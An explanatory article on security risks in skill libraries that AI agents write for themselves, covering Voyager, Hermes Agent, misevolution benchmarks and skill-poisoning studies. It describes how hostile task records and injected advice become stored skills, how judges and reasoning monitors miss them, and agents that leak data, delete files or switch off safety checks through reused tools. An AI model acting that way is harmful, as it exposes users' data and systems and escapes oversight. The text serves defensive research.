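# Supply chain risks in the tool libraries that AI agents write for themselves

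## How agents write, store and reuse their own tools

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by choosing an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading the result before choosing the next one. After a task, some agents write the procedure down as a *skill*, save it in a *skill library*, and look it up when they get a similar task. Researchers call an agent *self-evolving* if it changes its own library, memory or model as it works.

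A skill library resembles the stores of ready-made code that programmers use. Most software runs on components that other people wrote, and engineers call the components, tools and processes behind a program its *software supply chain*. Attackers often find it easier to tamper with one widely used component than to break into every program that uses it. An agent's library has the same weakness, because many later tasks may rely on a single entry.

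The word "skill" is loose. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers and found six senses of it, ranging from Python functions to small sets of extra model weights. The sense that matters for supply chains is a reusable procedure that an agent can call later, in the form of code, written instructions, or a folder holding both. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a formal version, S = (C, π, T, R):

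- C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no test of whether the skill suits the current situation and goal.
- π is the policy, meaning the steps themselves.
- T is the termination condition, which settles when the skill has finished or failed.
- R is the callable interface: a name, the inputs and the outputs.

Under this definition, a web search is a tool rather than a skill because it is one fixed operation with no steps or stopping rule of its own. Unlike a skill, a plan usually lasts for only one session, and a memory records what happened rather than how to do something. Whether something is a tool or a skill depends more on its history than its form, though. Li points out that the same Python function is a tool when someone supplies it from outside and a skill when the agent proposes, revises and keeps it.

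### The life of a skill

Suppose a user asks an agent to deploy a web service with Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. The first attempt fails. The agent reads some documentation, tries a different command, and the service starts. The log of everything the agent saw and did is the *task record*, which papers usually call a trajectory. The agent uses this record to write a skill named `deploy-k8s`, which contains a line on when to use it, the commands in the order that worked, and a note about the mistake that slowed it down.

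A week later the user wants to deploy another service, and the agent has to find the skill again. Many research systems do this with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from text so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system embeds each skill's description and the new task, ranks the skills by how close they are to the task, and gives the model the top few. The agent then runs `deploy-k8s`, revising it first if a command has changed, or writes a new skill if nothing fits. The user may also publish the skill, which lets strangers' agents install it.

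Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, a security study of self-evolving coding agents, write the storing step as one line. With L for the library and s(x) for the skill that the agent writes after task x:

L ← L ∪ {s(x)}

The new library is the old one plus the new skill. If the agent writes nothing, the library stays as it was.

The rule makes the library part of the agent's *state*, the stored information that persists and affects its behaviour. The agent's behaviour on task x depends on the model, the deployer's standing instructions, and R(x, L), the few skills that the system retrieves for x. The model and the instructions can stay fixed for months while L changes with the agent's work. So two copies of the same agent, running the same model, can respond differently to an identical request because they did different jobs the week before, and testing the model alone would not reveal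 this. Li goes further and treats the change from one library to the next as a learning rule that operates on files instead of model weights.

There is also a recursion in the rule. After n tasks the library is

Lₙ = L₀ ∪ {s(x₁), …, s(xₙ)},

and the agent wrote each s(xᵢ) with the skills in R(xᵢ, Lᵢ₋₁) in view. An early skill can therefore shape a later one, which can shape another after that. Deleting the early skill takes one element out of the set and leaves its descendants where they are.

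The union rule can only add skills to the library. Real systems need a broader rule, and *Skill-V* (2026) uses Lₘ₊₁ = Update(Lₘ, Dₘ), where Dₘ is a batch of tasks with their records and outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure). The update may add a skill, revise one, or leave the library unchanged. Li lists ten such operations, including merging, splitting and pruning skills, and distinguishes a *candidate* skill, which the agent has only written, from an *admitted* one. *Admission* is the decision to let a new or changed skill into the library that later tasks retrieve from. The bare union rule has no such step, so every skill the agent writes is admitted automatically.

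Pruning is hard to avoid in a long-lived library. In the controlled tests that Li reviews, agents can get worse at picking the right skill from one flat list once it reaches somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills, because new entries distract more than they help. The person or program that prunes the library needs permission to rewrite it.

### From Voyager to SKILL.md

The executable skill library goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played Minecraft using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 wrote a short program for a task such as crafting a stone shovel. The system ran the program in the game and used the error messages and game feedback in the next attempt. After each attempt, a second instance of GPT-4 checked whether the program had completed the task. If it had, the system added the program to the library, indexed by the embedding of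 a description that a cheaper model wrote. If the agent was still stuck after four rounds, it moved on to another task. For each new task, the system retrieved the five most relevant programs, showed them to GPT-4 and instructed it to write functions that later functions could build on.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. In a smaller experiment, they put the agents in a new world with four unfamiliar crafting tasks and gave each agent three tries per task. AutoGPT, another agent, failed all twelve tries on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. Voyager succeeded in eleven without its library and in all twelve with it, in fewer rounds. The samples are tiny, but they show that a library can be useful to an agent that did not write it, which gives people a reason to share libraries.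 However, the critic that accepted programs into the library checked only whether the task had succeeded, so a program that completed the task and also did something else could pass.

In the same month, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM), split the work between models to save money. An expensive model, the tool maker, wrote a Python function from three worked examples, tested it on three more, and packaged it with sample calls. A cheap model, the tool user, then applied the function to every later problem of that type. A third model, the dispatcher, compared each incoming request with the stored tools and either passed it to the tool user or set it aside as new. LATM's testing was a reasonable way to produce working examples but a weak form of review, because the tool maker wrote the tests for its own tool. When a test failed, the procedure repaired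 the function call inside the test and left the function unchanged. Only repeated failure stopped the tool from going forward.

Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. The packaging of skills also changed over this period. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced a folder format for skills, and in December it released the format as an open standard. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Each skill's folder must contain a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents.

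Agents load such a folder in stages. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, which together take about 100 tokens (word fragments). It reads the full SKILL.md file after picking that skill for a task, and opens the other files only as needed. The description, at most 1,024 characters long, serves as the applicability condition C. The model chooses a skill based on this description, which the skill's author writes to promote it.

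The Agent Skills format spread quickly. The day after the standard came out, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that its homepage already named Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the adopters, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex joined them a day later. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only two fields, a name and a description. It gives an author and a version number as examples of optional metadata, which anyone can fill in with anything, and it has no field for a signature or for the origin of the contents.

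People wrote most of the early SKILL.md folders, but Anthropic was already advising users to have Claude, its model, record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. Anthropic also hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

### Hermes Agent

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* is a deployed product that does this. People run the assistant on their own server and talk to it through a terminal or a messaging app. The company says it creates skills from experience and improves them during use.

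Hermes writes skills in two ways. The first happens openly, during a conversation, where the model has standing instructions to save any non-trivial workflow. According to Nous Research's *Skills System* page, this applies when the agent worked out a procedure worth repeating, when it hit dead ends before finding a path that worked, or when the user corrected it. The second is a background review that runs about once every ten turns. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), which reports experiments on Hermes, describes this review as a complete second agent turn of up to 16 steps, with access only to the memory and skill tools. The review can create a skill, patch one, or add supporting files. By default no human approves the result, though an optional setting holds each write for review.

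Nous Research wants these skills to record general lessons rather than a log of events. It wants each pitfall written as a general rule with one clause of explanation, without dates, quoted chat or the story of what went wrong. This keeps skills short and reusable, but it also removes the evidence, so a later reader who doubts a rule cannot tell from the skill which event led to it.

Hermes retrieves tools more simply than Voyager does. It lists their names and descriptions in the model's standing instructions, and the model reads the list and picks from it. Hermes doesn't rank the tools separately by embeddings, so the model itself judges which ones are similar to the new task.

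It is unclear whether skills of this kind make an agent better at its work. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had Hermes run a simulated online shop for 365 days, with three runs for each of eight models. Averaged over the models, its shops ended with 53.3% more in net assets than shops run by a minimal agent program called ReAct. But Hermes also had code execution, planning and memory, so the result does not show that the skills caused the gain. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Li cites another benchmark, SkillFlow-Bench, as showing that agents can use their skills often and gain little from them.

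A background program called the *curator* maintains the agent's skills. According to Nous Research's *Curator* page, it runs about once a week, when the agent has been idle for at least two hours. By default, it marks a skill stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30; *Practice Makes Unsafe* gives 30 and 90 days for the version it tested. The curator never deletes anything on its own, and the user can restore whatever it archives. In an optional phase, off by default, a model reads the agent-written skills, patches them, and merges overlapping skills into broader ones.

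The curator manages only the skills that the background review created, unless the user hands over others, but the review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including those the user wrote by hand and those from outside sources. In the version of Hermes used in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, guards stopped the review from editing skills that ship with Hermes and skills that the user had pinned. According to Nous Research's current documentation, the review can edit both, and each change is recorded in a ledger.

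### The vocabulary of supply chains

A *dependency* is outside code that a program or skill needs to run. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a programmer who installs one package may run dozens they never chose. Most packages come from a *registry*, a public or private service from which people install them. JavaScript programmers use npm, Python programmers use PyPI, and newer registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh offer skills. Some of the skill registries have already carried malicious skills. Hermes can also install skills from any GitHub repository whose folders are laid out correctly, so a publisher doesn't need a registry account or a release process.

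The *maintainer* of a package is the person or group with the right to publish new versions of it. Anyone who takes over the maintainer's account gets that right too. An *update* is a new version under the old name, and many programs fetch updates automatically, so the trust that people placed in last month's code passes to code that they have never seen. The usual protection is *pinning*, which fixes an installed item to one exact reviewed version. (Hermes uses the word differently. A pinned skill in Hermes is safe from deletion, but the agent can still edit its text.)

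A *signature* is a cryptographic mark on a file that lets the recipient check that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A signature does not show whether the file is safe to run. *Provenance* is the record of where an artifact came from, who or what made it, and from which inputs. For a skill from a website or GitHub, Hermes keeps the source address and a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents, so that it can detect later changes to the original.

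### One library, three sources

Consider a Hermes library with three entries, using names that appear in the documentation.

| Skill | How it arrived | Who can influence it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `google-workspace` | Shipped with Hermes | Nous Research and anyone whose contributions it accepts | Hermes updates; the background review |
| `k8s` | Installed from OpenAI's skills repository on GitHub | Anyone who can write to that repository | Updates that the user requests; the background review |
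| `deploy-k8s` | Written by the agent after a task | The user, and the authors of every web page, file, program output and older skill that the agent read during the task | Later tasks; the background review; the curator |

The people behind the top two entries hold accounts, so they can be counted and their accounts can be revoked. The list of possible contributors to `deploy-k8s` is open-ended, because anyone whose text ended up in the task record could have affected what the agent wrote, without logging in or submitting anything.

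The three kinds of skill can also mix. If `deploy-k8s` has the agent run a script from the `k8s` folder, `deploy-k8s` depends on OpenAI's repository. If the background review patches `google-workspace`, Hermes treats that skill as locally modified and stops overwriting it with new versions. Nous Research designed it this way so that updates would not wipe out improvements, but it would also block a security fix.

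It can also be hard to tell later who wrote a skill. Hermes stores a `created_by` field, but Nous Research warns against reading it as authorship, since it only determines whether the curator may manage the skill. A sample status printout in the documentation shows 112 skills outside the curator's control, including 34 that are older than the field and have no record of who wrote them.

One programmer writes an ordinary package, a colleague may review it, a maintainer publishes it and a stranger installs it. Plenty of bad code still gets through, but each person brings different knowledge and interests and has a chance to object. A self-evolving agent writes, reviews, publishes and uses its tools itself. Voyager's critic was another copy of GPT-4, and the background review in Hermes is another turn of the agent, working from the conversation it is supposed to learn from. If something in that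 conversation misled the model the first time, it may well mislead the model again during the review.

Packages are also made of code, which people can test and scan, whereas a skill may contain only written instructions. Li classes natural-language lessons as checkable only indirectly, by whether later tasks that use them succeed. Yet the model turns these instructions into commands and runs them with the agent's permissions. A malware scanner would not flag an instruction in `deploy-k8s` to skip the tests before deploying, but that instruction could affect every later deployment.

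## Unsafe tools written without any attacker

Even without an attacker, an agent can write a tool that works properly for its first task, save it to its skill library, and cause harm by reusing it weeks later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term *misevolution* for cases where an agent changes itself in the ordinary course of its work and the changes lead to harm that nobody intended. They studied self-training models, memories, workflows and tools. The tool experiments are the most relevant to skill libraries.

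### Twenty-five pairs of tasks

In the first experiment, an agent got two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write and store a tool. The second looked much the same but involved a security risk, such as an archive containing a file whose path led outside the folder. Shao and colleagues built 25 such pairs, each around a different known type of software flaw, and ran them with eight models. One of the eight, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also read the log of each second task and judged whether the agent had acted safely.

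On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, with rates from 56% to 76% depending on the model. The judge also sorted the failures by cause. Some came from a flaw in the stored tool itself, while others occurred when the agent used a sound tool unsafely, typically by leaving out a check.

| Model | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use | Unsafe cases out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 7 | 19 |
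| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Flawed tools caused 69 failures and unsafe use caused 62, so even perfect inspection of each tool on its own would miss almost half of the failures.

These numbers are rough. Only five cases separate the best model from the worst, and the best model, Gemini, was also the judge. Doctoral students re-marked all 25 cases for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B and mostly agreed with the judge (Cohen's kappa was 0.72 and 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody re-marked Gemini's own cases. The set-up is probably a bigger concern than the judge, because the agent's standing instructions promised a reward for creating helpful tools and did not mention security. The models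 also date from 2024 and 2025.

### Tools that work and have a flaw

One of the flawed tools checked whether a web address belonged to a given domain by comparing only the end of the address, so it counted `malicious_example.com` as part of `example.com`. That was good enough for the first task, but in the second the agent used the same function to decide which addresses to trust, and the function accepted the malicious one. The flaw does damage only if someone supplies a hostile address, but that person needs no access to the library or knowledge of it.

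Voyager and LATM both accepted a tool once it had worked, but working code is weak evidence of security, even when much newer models write it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code, and asked six coding agents to write a replacement from a description that never mentioned security. They set each problem at three sizes, from single functions to large parts of a program, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

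Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1% of the tasks. At least 65% of each of the six agents' working solutions were therefore vulnerable. Wu and colleagues picked hard cases where the original programmers had also made mistakes, so the vulnerability rate for everyday code should be lower. But small tools can be vulnerable too, since the agents' code was no more secure when they had less of it to write.

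Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, studied routine automation scripts of the kind that office workers request, which are closer to what a skill library holds. They gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Claude Code, which they used to review the scripts, found exploitable flaws in every one. Nine of the 17 types of flaw appeared in code from all three products, so switching models is unlikely to get rid of them.

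A flaw in a one-off script may do little harm because people run the script only once, but a library keeps the flawed code in use. The 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calls it a "capability ratchet" when agents keep acquiring tools and never give any up. Hermes does archive skills that go unused, but a flawed tool that the agent uses every week will stay.

### Sound tools in the wrong setting

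Shao and colleagues also wrote five more realistic pairs of tasks by hand. In one, a user asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 to strip the personal details from a customer database. The user said the columns always included `name` and `phone`, along with various business data. The agent wrote a tool called `identify_pii_columns` (PII stands for personally identifiable information), which checked column names against a fixed list of words such as "name" and "phone". This was reasonable for that database.

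The second request was to de-identify medical records before they went to the commercial team. The records contained names, phone numbers, postal codes, appointment times, hospital departments, medication, gender and age. The user wanted the agent to work quickly, with whatever it already had. The agent ran its old tool and approved the data for release with the postal codes, ages and departments still in it. None of these identifies a patient alone, but a combination of them can. For example, if only one 81-year-old in a postal district visits the oncology department, anyone who works out who she is can also see her medication.

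The agent used the same code for a customer database and then for medical records. The code relied on the assumption that names and phone numbers are the only details that matter, which was acceptable for the database but false for the medical records. The agent never wrote this assumption down, so it had no warning when it reused the code.

A skill can cause harm when a situation satisfies its applicability condition C but using the skill there is unsafe. A successful first task gives the agent only one example of safe use, which can't show where the skill stops being safe. Retrieval by similarity makes a mistake more likely, because a request to de-identify patients looks very much like a request to de-identify customers.

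The same thing happened with a tool for copying files. The agent had written `sync_directories` to make a test system's settings folder identical to the one used in development. When a user later asked it to update one database file on the live system, it chose the same tool. The tool would have deleted the other live settings because they were not in the folder that held the new file. A code scanner would be unlikely to flag this tool, since it is meant to remove extra files.

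These two examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often, and the request about the medical data came close to asking the agent to reuse what it had. Still, the benchmark results are consistent with them. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never secured their code when the weakness depended on a policy that the request didn't state. A rule against releasing anything that could identify a patient is a policy of this kind.

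### Whether the library is to blame

The 65.5% figure has no control group. An agent with an empty library might have written the same careless code in the second task, in which case storing the tool would have made no difference.

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a 25-case reuse test on 11 newer models. The unsafe rate averaged 43%, ranging from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. They report a rate of zero before the agents began to evolve, but they counted a failure only if the agent reused a stored tool with an unsafe outcome, so an agent with no stored tools could not fail. This count is also narrower than the earlier study's, which makes it hard to tell whether the fall from 65.5% to 43% reflects better models.

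*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the misevolution study for this gap and tries to fill it. It paired each self-evolving agent with a copy that could not change itself. Both worked as the personal assistant of a fictional user, with 89 files including email, calendars, finances and health records. Each sequence began with five ordinary tasks, during which the evolving agent could update one part of itself: its standing instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills. Five safety tests followed, with updating switched off. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

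The evolving agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the fixed agents failed none. Agents failed most often when they could change their tools and skills, in 134 of 240 tests (55.8%), compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. Some failures came from logic that suited one task but did damage in another. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when the caller requested it, so any later task that didn't make the request would expose them.

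The contrast of 316 to zero makes the fixed agents look much safer than they were. Das and colleagues revised each safety test up to five times, looking for a version on which the fixed agent stayed safe and the evolving one did not. Across all the versions they tried, the evolving agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents 833 times (24%). That comparison is fairer, although these tests also came from a search for failures. The effect of self-evolution looks real but moderate, and it comes on top of many mistakes that the agents would have made anyway. Failures also can't be traced to a particular tool, because the two agents differ in everything that the evolving one changed.

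People will accept this risk because the evolving agents complete more tasks. They completed 47.2% of the test tasks, while the fixed agents completed 35.7% of the same tasks.

### Code from outside

Agents also add tools to their libraries by wrapping other people's code. Shao and colleagues tested this with 371 samples, made by hiding harmful code in eight popular GitHub projects. The experiment simulates an attacker, but it mostly measures whether the agent checks the code. They asked six models to package each sample as a tool. Qwen3-235B refused most often, rejecting 27 of the 371 samples (7.28%). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B refused one each.

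This is partly because the instructions told the models to rely mainly on each project's readme file and to use the code only for reference. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to assess the project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. So these models could often recognise the harmful code but didn't look for it unprompted, and even with the added instruction they let through about three in ten samples. All 371 samples contained harmful code, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmless projects the models would have refused with that instruction.

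Newer models were only slightly more careful by default. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, they still accepted between 82% and 95% of the harmful projects. A safety reminder cut this to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Kimi K2 still accepted 87% and Doubao Seed 1.8 accepted 83%.

The reminder helped much less with tools that agents had written themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become very good at rejecting harmful projects, but its unsafe rate for self-written tools stayed at 40%. Kimi K2's rate rose from 40% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 56% to 16%, but no other model improved by more than four cases out of 25. This may be because a careful reader can find planted code, while the flaw in a self-written tool is often something missing, such as a check that nobody asked for.

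### Checking the agent's own tools

Shao and colleagues propose a two-stage check for self-written tools. A program would scan the code for known flaws before the tool entered the library. A language model would then judge the tool's safety again whenever the agent was about to reuse it in a new context. The second stage might have caught the problem with the medical records. Shao and colleagues did not test either stage.

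*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write small programs to check whether another agent's actions are dangerous, and keep them for reuse. More than 20% of the newly written programs had vulnerabilities. When a separate auditing agent reviewed and repaired them before reuse, the vulnerable share fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tasks with GPT-4o. The scorer was also a language model, so these figures leave out any flaw that both it and the auditor missed. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, harm in later sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0% when skills learned partly from malicious tasks were checked both when written and when reused.

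Another option is to monitor the agent's reasoning while it works, but this works poorly for tools. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning and tried to stop harmful responses. It caught about 90% of them when the agent had changed its standing instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when the agent had changed its tools and skills. In the cases the monitor misses, the agent's reasoning can be sensible, because the agent has only decided to call a tool that worked last time.

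## How false or hostile experience becomes a stored skill

Anyone whose text ends up in a task record may influence the skill an agent writes from it. An attacker can use this to change a library without having access to it, and honest mistakes, such as outdated forum advice, can enter the same way.

### From task record to skill

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, a study from the technology company Tencent, divide the process into four stages. The system loads a record, transforms it into a skill, stores the skill, and routes later tasks to it. A record e becomes the skill

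s = transform(load(e)),

and for a new task q the agent sees only what route(q, L) returns from the library L. The record e is absent from that last expression. Anything that the first two stages dropped is out of the agent's reach by then, unless the system kept a link to the record.

Suppose an agent is deploying a web service and the tests keep crashing. It finds a forum answer in which someone recommends skipping them because the current release of the testing tool has a bug. The agent skips the tests, and the service starts.

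When the system loads this record, the user's request, the forum answer and the agent's commands form one long text. A reader can still tell who wrote each part if its label survives, but some systems also pool records from many people. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that collects sessions from many users' agents, groups them by the skills they used, and labels each with those skills, any tool errors and a rough quality score. None of these labels identifies the user.

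A model then turns the record into a general procedure, deliberately dropping much of the detail. *SkillX* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns from successful runs, removes the trial and error, and summarises long feedback. *AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model to remove case-specific details and keep only portable rules. In the deployment example, these instructions, like those in Hermes, could remove both the forum and the bug and leave only a rule to skip the tests. The stored skill would then contain neither the original wording nor the circumstances in which the advice made sense.

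*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) measured a similar loss without any attacker. The source text contained a claim, marked as unverified, that someone had authorised an action. Five ordinary summarisers dropped the marking in 10% to 13% of cases, and memory compressors running on small models dropped it in 36% to 90%. The claim survived, so a later reader would find an authorisation and no reason to doubt it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering memories by source fails after such a summary, because the summary has already removed the information about the source.

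The system stores the finished skill separately from the record. In SkillX, a skill that carries out part of a task has a name, the tool calls, and a document describing its inputs, outputs and use. Filters check that the tools exist and that the calls are valid, which catches broken skills but not bad advice. Ying and colleagues confirmed that deleting the record doesn't delete the skill.

A skill library doesn't have to lose the source, however. The system in *Anything2Skill* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores each skill with the identity of its source document, the position of the relevant passage and an excerpt. A person who doubted the rule about tests could look up the forum answer and see that it concerned one bug. The system can also discard a candidate skill that the source doesn't support. This guards against skills the model invents, but a false skill can still pass if a false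 source supports it.

By the routing stage, the forum answer is in the agent's own library in the same format as every other entry, with nothing to show the model that a stranger wrote it. The user may not notice either. AutoSkill, for example, instructs its model never to mention that it has retrieved skills.

### Who can influence a record

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the attack surface includes anything an agent can observe that may influence what it stores. This extends the problem of *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions contained in outside material. An ordinary injection affects the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent turns the material into a skill, the skill can also affect later sessions and, in a shared library, people whose agents never saw the original material.

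*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identified four channels through which harmful material can enter an agent's memory. Agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit, and existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks. A self-evolving agent is probably also easier to exploit, because it is supposed to learn from as much of its experience as it can.

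In a system like SkillClaw, anyone who uses the assistant contributes sessions to the shared pool, so an attacker can add hostile sessions without planting a web page.

SkillClaw tests changes to skills before releasing them. Each night, it runs the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day, and a model compares the results. The new version replaces the old one only if it performs better. Ma and colleagues conclude that the deployed skills do not get worse over time, but the comparison measures only task success and stability. Like Voyager's critic, it could approve a version that performs better but also leaks a file.

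### What SkillJack found

Ying and colleagues tested the whole route with 150 task records: 65 hostile ones, 65 openly malicious counterparts and 20 clean ones. They fed the records to SkillX and Anything2Skill without changing either system. The harmful behaviours included leaking data, gaining extra privileges and making unauthorised payments. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, performed every step, including writing the skills, choosing among them and judging whether they were malicious.

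The judge flagged nearly all of the 65 hostile records but far fewer of the skills that came from them. Anything2Skill appears twice in the table because it can read a record either as a document or as a conversation.

| System | Hostile records that produced a skill | Records flagged | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX | Essentially all | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Anything2Skill, document mode | 27 of 65 | 100% | 44.4% |
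| Anything2Skill, conversation mode | 7 of 65 | 100% | 28.6% |

The two Anything2Skill rows suggest that it helps to keep track of who said what. In conversation mode, the system learns only from the user's turns and ignores the agent's own, which contained the harmful actions. It also rejects one-off tasks. In document mode, it reads everything as one text, and almost four times as many hostile records produced skills. But an agent that learns only from its user can't save what it worked out for itself, such as the commands in `deploy-k8s`.

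Document mode produced no skills from the 65 openly malicious records and none from 38 of the 65 hostile ones. But SkillX turned the openly malicious records into 241 skills, and the judge flagged only 27.0% of them.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the systems would pick the harmful skills for later tasks. They counted a task as triggered when the system selected a skill for it and a proxy test classed that skill as a policy violation. The trigger rates were 56.2% for SkillX (18 of 32 tasks) and 89.2% for Anything2Skill (58 of 65). These are not rates of successful attack, because no agent carried out a harmful action on a live service.

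The proxy combined the AI judge with a list of suspicious text patterns, the same two detectors as in the first experiment. A skill that neither detector flagged could not count as a trigger. The trigger rates therefore can't show that the undetected skills do harm, and the two results together don't support the claim that most of the skills were both undetected and effective.

The libraries were also unrealistic, since a real one would have many more good skills to choose from. Of the 356 skills in the SkillX library, 305 came from poisoned records, so a system choosing at random would have picked one of those 86% of the time. All 30 skills in the Anything2Skill library came from hostile records, which helps explain why harmful skills turned up for 19 of 20 clean tasks.

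In an additional test, the model wrote programs for four tasks with poisoned skills loaded, and three contained code that matched a list of dangerous calls. This is closer to an actual compromise than the trigger rates are, but four tasks are too few to give a useful rate.

### Hidden intent or missing context

Ying and colleagues interpret the fall in detection as whitewashing, in which the pipeline rewrites a malicious record so that its intent no longer shows. A simpler explanation is that the judge has less information. One of the extracted skills created a payment in the payment app Venmo, as many legitimate skills do. The record shows whether the user wanted the payment and who received the money, but the skill may show neither, in which case a judge could not tell from the skill that anything was wrong.

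Part of the fall in detection for SkillX probably comes from splitting each record into several skills. The 65 hostile records became 264 skills, about four per record. If only one in four contained the harmful step, even a perfect judge would flag about 25% of the skills, which would make the 11.4% result much less striking. Ying and colleagues do not report how many skills contained a harmful step. Splitting can't explain the result for Anything2Skill's document mode, where 27 records produced only 30 skills and detection still fell from 100% to 44.4%.

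Another of their experiments does support the idea that names and documentation disguise the skills. The judge flagged 11 of 30 SkillX skills when given only the code, but 3 of the same 30 when also given the name and documentation. For Anything2Skill, the numbers were 14 and 8 out of 30. The judge caught fewer skills with the added text because the pipeline had given them harmless-sounding names and descriptions.

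Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. The descriptions mislead the judge, but removing them raises detection in SkillX only to 37%, far below 98.5%. Missing context and harmless fragments could explain the rest of the gap. The samples are small and the judge is not very consistent. It flagged 12 of 27 document-mode outputs in one test and 8 of 30 in another. A better experiment would have people mark the skills that contain a harmful step, then show those skills to the judge with and without the original records.

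Either explanation gives someone running a library a reason to check the record before turning it into a skill, while the evidence is still there. How practical this is depends on how many honest records the judge would also flag, which the figures for hostile records don't measure. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a proof by Louck that inspecting a memory's content or lineage is not a sound defence once summarising has obscured where the memory came from. On this account, the system has to record the origin when it writes the memory.

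### Three conditions for a poisoned skill

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, studied an attacker who contributes a few records to a shared pool and can read the existing skills, but can't edit the library or see other people's records. They identify three conditions for such an attack to succeed:

- *Inclusion*: the hostile records get past any filters and reach the model that writes skills.
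- *Attribution*: the model credits the harmful behaviour as a reusable lesson, and doesn't dismiss it as an accident, a one-off or bad advice.
- *Realisation*: the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the finished skill.

All three have to hold, so the chance of success is a product:

P(poisoned skill) = P(inclusion) × P(attribution, given inclusion) × P(realisation, given both).

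A defence can target any of the three factors. Attribution sets skill poisoning apart from older attacks on stored documents, in which the harmful text only has to be retrieved. In skill poisoning, a model must first classify the behaviour as worth learning.

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave SkillClaw batches of 30 records about spreadsheet work, three of them hostile, and had it revise an existing spreadsheet skill. They tested six models and four kinds of harm, using harmless stand-ins for the real targets, and ran 25 trials of each combination. The harmful behaviour ended up in the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). They then ran 600 trials on Trace2Skill (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system that analyses each record separately and merges the resulting lessons, and the attack succeeded in 369 (61.5%).

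| Kind of harm | SkillClaw, out of 150 | Trace2Skill, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking data | 137 | 101 |
| Deleting source files | 139 | 124 |
| Changing where packages come from | 124 | 116 |
| Switching off safety checks | 146 | 28 |

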